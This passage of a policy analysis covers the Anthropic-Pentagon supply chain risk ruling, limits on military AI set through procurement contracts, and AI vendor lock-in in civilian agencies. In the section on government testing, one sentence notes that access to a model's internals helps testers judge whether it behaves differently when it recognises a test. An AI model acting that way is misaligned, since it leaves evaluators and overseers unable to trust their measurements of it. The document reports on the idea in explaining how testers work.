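The ruling depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word must mean something malicious, because it ends a list that begins with sabotage. The majority read it as "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, and decided that motive was irrelevant. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can create a supply chain risk even if it tells the customer exactly what it has done.

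The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. It excused the lack of notice on grounds of urgency, since the war with Iran began within days of the break (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). It also reasoned that hearing from Anthropic first would not have changed Hegseth's decision.

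The record in Lin's case seems to give this reasoning little factual support. The refusals that the government's lawyers cited happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it heard of it. The dispute over the foreign operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

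At the hearing in May, Katsas raised a broader worry that the model was "unpredictable" even if Anthropic had no way to switch it off. *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (Axios, 2026) pointed out that the same is true of other AI models. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok would not make the Pentagon's systems any easier to inspect. The majority is more convincing when it defers to the people who run the armed forces. Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary must decide how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

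Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had passed the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and that it did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security.

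Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm that advises contractors, gives two examples of where this could lead. A logistics company might refuse to send its staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud company might say it will cut off a government that doesn't pay. If control over a service is enough, either could count as a supply chain risk. Henderson's reading fits the purpose of the law better and leaves a supplier room to bargain. If the majority's ruling stands, the Pentagon has a powerful threat against the firms it depends on.

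On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor. A week later 17 former national security officials backed the request. They called the review a "sham process" in which the decision came before the reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026). Courts seldom grant such requests, but a dissent and a contrary ruling in California improve Anthropic's chances.

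### Who decides what the model may do?

The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders should have command because, unlike a company's executives, they answer to voters for how the country fights. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered, at a meeting in December, to allow exceptions to one of its bans if the department called the company for approval whenever it needed one. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier to answer the phone. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that such limits create uncertainty in operations when the supplier's product is critical to the mission.

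The Pentagon also has reason to worry that it cannot fully inspect the models it uses. A developer shapes a model's behaviour in training, and tests before deployment may miss a refusal that appears only in unusual conditions. Government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models were too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would hardware. The Pentagon therefore has to trust the developer, which is harder when the developer openly disagrees with it about how to use the model.

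Anthropic's best argument is that the dispute called for no more than a change of supplier. A company may decide what it sells, and Anthropic had said which uses it considered unsafe and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin agreed that the department was free to buy elsewhere. Anthropic told the appeals court that Hegseth "did not discover malicious code, hidden access, or covert ties to a foreign adversary", in a brief quoted in MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026). The company had objected in public to what the government wanted to do, as any citizen or company may.

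Both arguments would be easier to reconcile if the Pentagon had had several suppliers. With four models on its classified networks, it could have used another for the tasks Anthropic ruled out, and the bans would have been a drawback of one product. Because Claude was the only model there, the bans limited what the military could do with AI on those networks. Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted a "veto" was therefore partly true, but much of that veto came from the Pentagon's decision to rely on one model.

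### Seven months to remove one model

A department memo of 5 March gave the Pentagon's offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. They missed that deadline by about a month, and on 10 September they still had roughly a tenth of the classified work to move.

Many civilian agencies needed only days to stop using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it did not yet know how much it relied on Claude. An agency that offers Claude as one of several chatbots can just remove it, whereas the Pentagon had to rebuild and recertify systems that used it.

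The first two months were the worst for the Pentagon, before it signed agreements with other companies for its classified networks on 1 May. The war with Iran began during those months, and Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reported in April that the armed forces were still using Claude in the conflict. Commanders evidently thought that losing Claude in the middle of a war would do more harm than keeping it. The D.C. Circuit did not think this continued use undermined the designation, because it considered the continuing work with Anthropic limited.

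Anthropic could do little to exploit the Pentagon's need for Claude in those months, because the copies on classified systems worked without the company's involvement. If Anthropic had withdrawn, the military would have lost new versions and technical support, but the old version would have kept running. Ukraine's position with Starlink is much weaker, since SpaceX can switch off a satellite service. A buyer that already has a working copy of a model has time to find a replacement, and seven months was enough for the Pentagon to do so.

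It is harder to tell how much worse the work became. Some staff and contractors had complained, but Michael told reporters in September that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had led the talks with Anthropic and was defending the outcome, so his account needs confirmation from users. He may still be right, since the replacements were newer models.

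In Vincent's report of the same week, an unnamed official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is weaker evidence about the switch than it seems, because the official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, where users could not build agents or connect the AI to their email. Claude had never been available there, so the ban did not remove it. Most of the gap probably comes from restrictions on the government's network, many of which would have applied to Claude too.

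### Mythos

Officials who could do without Claude still wanted a newer Anthropic model. On 7 April the company announced a programme to use Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, to find and fix weaknesses in important software. It briefed several agencies and gave some of them access. On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed possible cooperation. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy the model. NASA had cut off at least some access to Claude only weeks before, and the National Security Agency belongs to the department that had excluded Anthropic.

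Lin saw this as further proof that officials did not really fear sabotage. It also shows how quickly a firm's leverage can change with its products. Rival developers had models that could do most of what Claude did for military analysts, so the Pentagon could do without Claude. Mythos offered something that agencies were apparently unwilling to wait for. But this renewed interest did not restore Anthropic's place in Pentagon contracts, and the department reaffirmed the designation in June, two months after Mythos appeared.

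### What Anthropic lost

The government's power over Anthropic came mainly from its ability to frighten away other customers. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year on average. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be at least 20 times the contract's average annual value.

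More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients if the measures stayed in place.

Lin blocked most of them within a month. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company at the time. Anthropic has since said the designation has cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It has not published a breakdown, and the figure is hard to check because nobody knows which contracts it would have won.

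Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, the day after the government urged the appeals court to leave the designation in place. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* reported in September that the company was aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion. If the designation had reduced that value by $20 billion, shareholders would have lost 1%. Investors knew about the exclusion when they bought the shares. They might have paid more without it, so the listing does not measure the damage, but it shows that Anthropic did not need the Pentagon to survive.

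### Why neither side gave way

By the end of November, neither side had enough leverage to win the concessions it wanted. Although Anthropic had been the only supplier on the classified networks, it could not keep its two bans in the contract. The Pentagon had threatened it with ruin but could not make it drop them. Both sides had acceptable alternatives to conceding. The Pentagon could turn to rival developers with models almost as good and fewer objections, and Anthropic had its private customers.

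Both alternatives depended on circumstances that other disputes may lack. The Pentagon had a cabinet secretary's order behind the change, a very large budget and several capable developers in its own country. A small state that relied on a foreign firm might take much longer to switch, or find that nobody would sell to it on better terms. The Pentagon also replaced only a language model and kept Palantir's platform, so seven months is a poor estimate of how long replacing Palantir would take.

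Anthropic was large enough to absorb the loss and got an injunction 17 days after it sued. A young company that earned most of its money from defence would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms before a court ruled. Even Anthropic might have accepted them if Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth's wider ban. The court's protection against that ban mattered at least as much to the outcome as anything Anthropic could have withheld from the Pentagon.

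## Who sets and checks the rules when military AI is bought by contract?

The two bans that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over were terms in a purchase contract, although they dealt with surveillance and killing, which most people would expect a legislature to regulate. Congress has passed no general law on what the armed forces may do with AI models. Older laws on privacy, intelligence and war still apply, but they were not written with such models in mind. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law, calls the result "regulation by contract" in her Lawfare essay *Military AI Policy by Contract*, and argues that contracts are the wrong place for these rules.

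### How a contract comes to do the work of law

A developer sells its model with a usage policy, and a buyer who signs the contract accepts the policy's limits. These limits can prohibit uses that no statute forbids, but they apply only to that buyer's use of that model. The Pentagon may therefore use another developer's model for something the first developer prohibits, and a developer and buyer can agree to drop a limit at any time.

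In January 2026 Hegseth set out to remove such limits, making a general rule about military AI through instructions to his own purchasing staff. His strategy memo gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under this all lawful purposes standard, a supplier may not forbid any use the law allows. The memo also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman reads this as covering the safeguards inside a model as well as the contract's terms.

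The rule may spread to civilian government. The Pentagon is the federal government's largest technology buyer, and Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon's terms can become de facto rules elsewhere. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has already drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing to produce an analysis because of the supplier's policies.

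The terms a supplier can insist on also depend on how the government buys. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) describes the most common route, in which an agency buys AI as ordinary commercial software on commercial terms. The Pentagon has preferred Other Transaction agreements, which fall outside the main federal purchasing rules and leave almost everything to negotiation. They save time, but one expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. Anthropic's prototype contract of July 2025 was an Other Transaction agreement. But Claude reached Maven through Palantir, so the limits on its use there may have depended partly on a private agreement between two companies.

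### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains the main clauses of the company's February deal for classified networks. Google made a deal in late April, but its contract is not public. The known terms come from a report by the technology news site The Information, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

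| | All lawful purposes, with no added terms | OpenAI | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | Forbidden only where the law forbids it | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data the government buys | No domestic mass surveillance, perhaps only if it lacks "appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Autonomous weapons | Forbidden only where the law forbids them | The model may not direct them independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Not without "appropriate human oversight and control" |
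| Safety filters | None that block a lawful use | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Who interprets the limits | The government | The government first, though OpenAI's filters can block a use | The government, and Google has no veto over lawful operations |
| Who can see a breach | The government | The government, and OpenAI through its own monitoring and cleared staff | The government, with no monitoring by Google reported |
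| Supplier's remedy | Whatever the parties negotiate | Ending the contract | None reported |

OpenAI's clause on weapons adds little to the "all lawful purposes" standard. It applies only where law, regulation or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control, so the Pentagon could narrow the ban by relaxing its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published clauses only partly support this. They date the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons when citing its testing requirements, but the sentence on human control refers to department policy without a date.

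The technical limits look stronger. OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That argument is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, or for software in a data centre that proposes targets to an officer who approves each one in seconds.

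The surveillance clause is more substantive, largely because OpenAI renegotiated it. The first version barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, customers began a boycott, and on 2 March OpenAI announced new wording. The contract now also bars the National Security Agency and the department's other intelligence agencies from using the service without a new agreement.

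Tillipman objects to two phrases in the new text. The opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", may mean that the clause forbids only what the law already forbids. The clause also covers only intentional surveillance. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign network and it returned profiles of the Americans who had been in touch with that network, the Pentagon could call the profiles a by-product of lawful work. The first objection is weaker, because the new text specifically rules out tracking Americans with bought data, which would be an odd addition if the clause only repeated existing law.

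Google's terms give it much less control. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The rest of the contract might contain firmer restrictions, but Google has promised to help adjust its filters, which were its most practical means of enforcing a limit. Hundreds of Google employees had urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, warning in a letter reported by the Miami Herald that secrecy could hide harmful uses from them.

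Even less is known about the other companies that signed up for the classified networks on 1 May. The Pentagon announced that it would put their tools to "lawful operational use", and The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumed that the others had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. The reported differences between OpenAI and Google make that doubtful. One supplier said its agreement required human oversight in some situations, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Pentagon to use AI on classified systems after tech deals* (2026). A Pentagon official admitted that some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts.

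### What happens when the two sides disagree

If OpenAI concluded that an intelligence unit was using its model to watch Americans, but the Pentagon's lawyers considered the work lawful, the unit would probably carry on while the two sides argued. Under an ordinary federal contract, the supplier must usually keep working during a dispute and claim compensation afterwards, which can take years. An Other Transaction agreement has only the dispute procedure that the parties wrote into it.

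OpenAI could end the contract, but by then the surveillance would already have happened. The government might also refuse to let the company leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials were ready to use government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic withdrew it before a replacement was available. The threat to leave is therefore least reliable when the armed forces depend most on the supplier, because they then have the most reason to force it to stay.

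Tillipman thinks OpenAI's "safety stack", its set of filters and monitoring tools, may be the most meaningful protection in the deal because a filter can stop a forbidden use before it happens. But the contract permits use for all lawful purposes, and the published clauses do not specify what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped the government would work with the company because its models were good, "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to promise to do whatever the government wanted.

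If Altman is right, OpenAI's restrictions depend on its technical lead. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said avoiding reliance on one firm was a reason for the Google deal. A second supplier also makes every supplier's restrictions easier to get around, since officials can take a task that one firm blocks to another.

### Public rules and the bills before Congress

The main public rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and sets up a review process for new systems, but it does not ban weapons that select their own targets. The department has never clearly defined the phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Because the directive is department policy, the Pentagon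 can rewrite it without asking Congress.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence authorisation bill for 2027 that would put the review process into law and explain what human judgment involves. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, stop them and take manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind their choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses. Senator Mark Kelly added a requirement that humans keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The bill would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets.

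The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several rival Democratic bills. This is a serious gap, because surveillance is the subject on which Anthropic and OpenAI most wanted protection beyond existing law. The House version would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

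None of these provisions had become law by early December. The House passed its bill on 22 July, but the Senate never debated its own because a vote to begin debate failed that month. Staff from the two chambers have been negotiating a compromise, and Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they expected to release it within days. Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century, so some version will probably pass, but negotiators may drop the rules on military AI. If Congress misses its deadline of 3 January 2027, both bills expire, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill that the Senate text largely follows, is in line to chair the committee after that and could bring it back.

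A new law would still need people to enforce it. The Senate text relies on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, but the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two thirds. Earlier, while Congress was drafting the authorisation law for 2026, Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the bill would roll back testing requirements and reduce the cost data that contractors must disclose. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that companies treat many military AI systems as proprietary, so the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor how they perform.

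### What the contracts released to The Intercept disclosed

In September 2026, a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit made public more than 400 pages of contract papers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 and their later amendments. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the contract language it quotes comes from government files.

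The papers cover much more than software sales. All four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is going, and run simulated crises with its staff. Google also agreed to brief it on how adversaries use AI. In return, the companies could receive test data for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for buying more AI. Knowing those plans would put a company in a good position to negotiate its next contract.

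The companies also had to forecast the risks of their own future models, so that new abilities would not surprise the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls this a conflict of interest. She says the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and focus on dangers that suit the companies, such as an arms race that calls for more AI. She is right about the conflict, but nobody outside a developer knows as much about its next model, so a government that refused the forecasts would know less. The greater risk is that officials have no independent forecast to compare them with.

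An amendment dated 27 February allows OpenAI to place engineers with military staff, including combatant commands. The government completely blacked out the amendment's "System Oversight" section, so the public cannot tell whether it explains who checks for breaches of OpenAI's limits. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, which might.

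In two other documents, the Pentagon asks OpenAI to make its model refuse military requests less often. OpenAI and the Pentagon said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such term. Even so, the drafts fit Hegseth's instruction to avoid models with built-in limits.

Developers may know very little about how the military uses their products. According to The Intercept, a reporter asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he answered that he did not know. A company that lacks this information cannot tell whether the customer has kept to the company's limits. OpenAI's arrangement includes its own monitoring and on-site staff, so OpenAI could in principle check compliance better, provided that those employees can see the relevant work and report what they find.

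### What governments learn from the firms

Officials also rely on developers to tell them what new models can do. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they kept the methods and the names of the algorithms secret. Two days earlier the White House had repeated its assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). After a briefing from Washington, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the finding was new and valid, The Record reported.

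Governments could check this discovery once they had it, because a mathematical weakness is much easier to confirm than to find. A developer's assurance that its model is reliable enough for combat has no similarly short proof, so officials would have to check it by running a great many tests themselves under realistic conditions.

Britain tests advanced models through its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, and the United States does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. In late 2024 the two bodies jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. They had access because the developers agreed to give it, and neither body had the power to demand it.

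Testers can learn something from the public product, but its safeguards may hide what the model can do. If it refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or the safeguards blocked it. They need a version with the safeguards turned off, which only the developer can provide, and they need it early enough to act on the results. Seeing the model's reasoning and internal workings also helps them judge whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

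Open-weight models are easier to examine because testers don't need the developer's permission. The American centre tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. Governments can therefore investigate some foreign models more freely than the closed American models their own armed forces rely on.

Tests of a public model may also reveal little about the military version. If Google changes its filters at the Pentagon's request, the version on the classified network may accept tasks that the public one refuses. Somebody has to test the altered system again, with the prompts and connections that soldiers will use.

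The Trump administration has so far relied on the companies' cooperation. It finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News reported on it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders could not see what access the developers had promised. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord, which is also voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

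At the meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor may find problems that a company has missed or kept quiet about, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. The government gains expertise of its own only if it can see the audit results and has staff who understand them.

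### A useful check or private lawmaking?

The case for letting suppliers set limits is strongest where no law applies. Legislators can take years to deal with a new kind of surveillance, while a developer can immediately refuse to support it. A refusal can also draw public attention to an issue that would otherwise stay hidden. Few people would have heard about the Pentagon's terms if Anthropic had signed them, and OpenAI would probably have kept its weaker surveillance clause without the protests that followed.

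The opposite view is that nobody elected these companies. A writer in Lawfare asks readers to imagine a future president whose supplier, perhaps xAI, refuses to let its model help process asylum claims or enforce civil rights. People who admired Anthropic's stand might call that sabotage. The writer also notes that Anthropic's limits are debatable, since autonomous weapons might reduce casualties. A company can also drop its limits as freely as it adopted them, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it ended its total ban on military use.

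This criticism also applies to the Pentagon's approach. Unelected officials negotiate the contracts, nobody votes on the terms, and the public sees them only if a company publishes them or a newspaper sues. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Tillipman and Castro therefore call on Congress to step in. Tillipman also looks to the courts.

Procurement can still be useful. The Lieber Institute's *CyCon 2026 Series*, from the US military academy at West Point, argues that governments should use procurement to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements before a supplier has finished the design. For example, a contract could require a targeting system to record why it proposed each target. This is compatible with Tillipman's argument, because the state would be using the contract to carry out a public rule. She objects to the Pentagon using contracts where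 no such rule exists, and then striking out the limits that suppliers propose.

As in the Anthropic dispute, a supplier's limits on use restrain the armed forces only while no rival can do the job. The company's executives are then making decisions that belong to elected representatives, so the limits are hardest to justify in a democracy when they are most effective. They make sense as a stopgap until Congress acts, especially on surveillance, where the current bills are weakest.

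Congress could check the existing contracts without a new law. Its defence committees can ask for classified papers, including the unpublished oversight section of OpenAI's agreement. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised to examine the department's contracts with private companies. Democrats also plan to investigate federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools and how AI companies disclose safety incidents, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

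## How do civil services become tied to AI suppliers?

Civilian offices usually become tied to an AI supplier gradually. A supplier offers its product free or nearly free, so an agency can start using it without a long tender. Staff get used to the product and keep their work in it, and technicians connect it to the agency's data. The people who knew the old way of doing the job leave, and nobody trains others to do it. When the offer ends, the agency has to weigh the new price against the difficulty of switching, and it may pay even though a rival charges less.

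### Microsoft's free upgrades

The US government went through most of these steps with security software. After Russian hackers exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal federal data, President Biden asked technology companies in 2021 to help improve the government's defences. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and gave agencies its advanced security tools free for up to a year. The tools normally came with a licence that cost nearly 60% more than the one many federal employees had, and agencies had resisted paying the difference for years.

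ProPublica's interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer suggest that installation mattered as much as price. Microsoft had recently offered a free trial of a single security tool, but fewer agencies accepted than it had hoped. This time it sent consultants to set up the software and train agency staff. Its salespeople also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival products, which left agencies that followed this advice with fewer existing products to return to. When the free period ended, the Pentagon and many civilian agencies began to pay.

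Microsoft replied that the administration had asked for urgent help and that agencies were free to buy elsewhere. Some agencies may have renewed simply because the tools were good. But former sales staff said a vice president had asked for forecasts of which customers would be paying by the end of the offer, so the company evidently expected many to stay.

In April 2026 ProPublica compared this episode with the government's new deals for AI chatbots. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because security software runs throughout an agency's computer systems and removing it leaves a gap that hackers can use. A chatbot may be just a page in a browser, so price and staff habits matter more in keeping the agency as a customer.

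### The one-dollar chatbots

The General Services Administration (GSA) started its OneGov programme in April 2025 to negotiate one price for the whole federal government, instead of having each agency negotiate its own. That August, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT for $1, and similar offers followed. GSA (2025) announced the price of Claude as $1 for an entire agency for up to a year, though some press reports give it as $1 per user.

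The table compares those first prices with the ones in GSA's *Buy SI*, the price list that the agency updated on 25 November 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which GSA now uses in place of AI.)

| Product | Introductory price, per agency | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | $1 | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Anthropic's Claude | $1 | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
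| Google's Gemini | $0.47 | Same price until February 2027 |
| xAI's Grok | $0.42 | Same price until March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 | Same price until March 2027 |

By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Far fewer may use them. OpenAI counted just over a million users, including those in state and local governments.

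In its September announcement of the new OpenAI deal, GSA said its AI agreements had saved about $1.4 billion, but it did not explain the calculation. If the figure is the difference between the normal price and what agencies paid, the suppliers gave away about $400 worth of AI for each employee with access. The $1.4 billion would then also be a rough estimate of the bill if every agency had to renew at the normal price and kept buying as much.

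That has not happened so far. The three largest deals were due to expire on 30 September 2026. OpenAI replaced its offer with a 27-month agreement under which agencies pay half the usual rate for tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. It also waived its $15 monthly fee per user, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported. Anthropic extended its old price by a month and then offered 40% off. Google has extended its 47-cent price twice.

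Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, warned in March that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal". She was partly right. Agencies that had paid a dollar for unlimited access to ChatGPT or Claude now pay according to how much they use it. But they pay much less than the list price, probably because several developers want the business and none could be sure that agencies would stay. A federal official had told agencies to expect prices to "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*.

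The new terms make it easier for agencies to leave but harder for them to budget. An agency that stops using ChatGPT stops paying, because the agreement has no minimum order. But a few heavy users can account for most of the bill, and the research firm Gartner complains that suppliers do not explain clearly how they count tokens, as FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* reported. A percentage discount doesn't cap the price either, because the supplier sets the rate being discounted. Agencies have not published what they have paid since October, so the cost of the renewals is not yet known.

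### What it costs to switch

An agency may stay with a more expensive product because of the cost of switching. In a hypothetical example, an agency pays $20 a month for each of its 10,000 users, or $2.4 million a year, while a rival would charge $1.8 million. Switching would save $600,000 a year, but retraining staff, transferring data and rebuilding connections would cost $3 million, so the agency would need five years to recover the money.

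The $3 million is only $300 per user. If an hour of staff time costs $50, six hours of retraining for each person would use up the whole sum, leaving nothing for moving files. A free first year would have saved the agency $2.4 million, less than it now has to spend to leave the supplier.

The current supplier can therefore charge more than its rival, up to the rival's price plus the yearly share of the cost of moving. If officials plan three years ahead, the limit is the rival's $1.8 million plus $1 million in moving costs, or $2.8 million a year, which is about $23 per user each month. If the agency had kept its files in common formats and could move for $1 million in total, the limit would fall to about $2.1 million a year. The existing price of $2.4 million would then be above the limit, and a move would pay for itself in 20 months.

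Trump's order of 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products was a rare test of what a government loses when it drops an AI supplier. Within days, the State Department had switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Diplomats could keep working, but with an older model whose information, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), stopped at May 2024, almost two years earlier.

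The move was quick partly because StateChat belongs to the department. Staff kept using the same chatbot while technicians changed the model underneath. GSA's USAi platform, which offers agencies models from several developers, works similarly. GSA removed Anthropic's models from it on the day of Trump's order and said it would restore them after the court's injunction of 26 March (GSA, 2026).

Agencies still wanted Claude after leaving it quickly. By October Anthropic was reporting about eight times as many weekly users of its government version as in February. The Department of Health and Human Services, which had told its staff in March to look for alternatives, announced in October that it intended to buy Claude models without a competition, according to The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). That may reflect lock-in, or the department may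 think Claude is the best product. An agency that had done without Claude for a time was in a good position to compare it with the alternatives.

Tillipman thinks that habits, more than technology, keep people with one chatbot. She said in a webinar in August that she would cry if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. A shared interface can preserve the way staff ask questions, but it may not preserve instructions that someone has spent months adjusting to one model. We can learn little about those losses from the StateChat case, since nobody has published a comparison of the work before and after.

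### What auditors have counted

Auditors have counted the AI tools that governments use, but they have not measured how hard those tools would be to replace. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) that 11 agencies reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. These totals are a poor measure of dependence because a minor writing aid and a system that helps decide benefit claims each count as one use.

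GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) gives a better picture of how dependence starts. The auditors studied 13 purchases at four departments and agencies and read 44 contracts and agreements. GAO chose the cases for variety, so the results may not hold for the whole government. Still, several cases match the steps towards lock-in.

GSA itself acquired a chatbot it had not asked for when a supplier added one to software for tracking building maintenance. An agency that gets AI this way hasn't set any terms for it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a tool that looks for storm damage in aerial images, but did not secure the right to share the results with some federal and state partners. Its staff noticed that the model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart. They told the supplier but kept no record of the problem, and the agency later extended its use of the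 supplier by 12 months. Officials elsewhere in the agency may now rely on the tool without knowing about the problem.

Slow purchasing also favours the current supplier. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award. An agency that needs two years to replace a supplier can hardly threaten to leave in a negotiation that ends next month.

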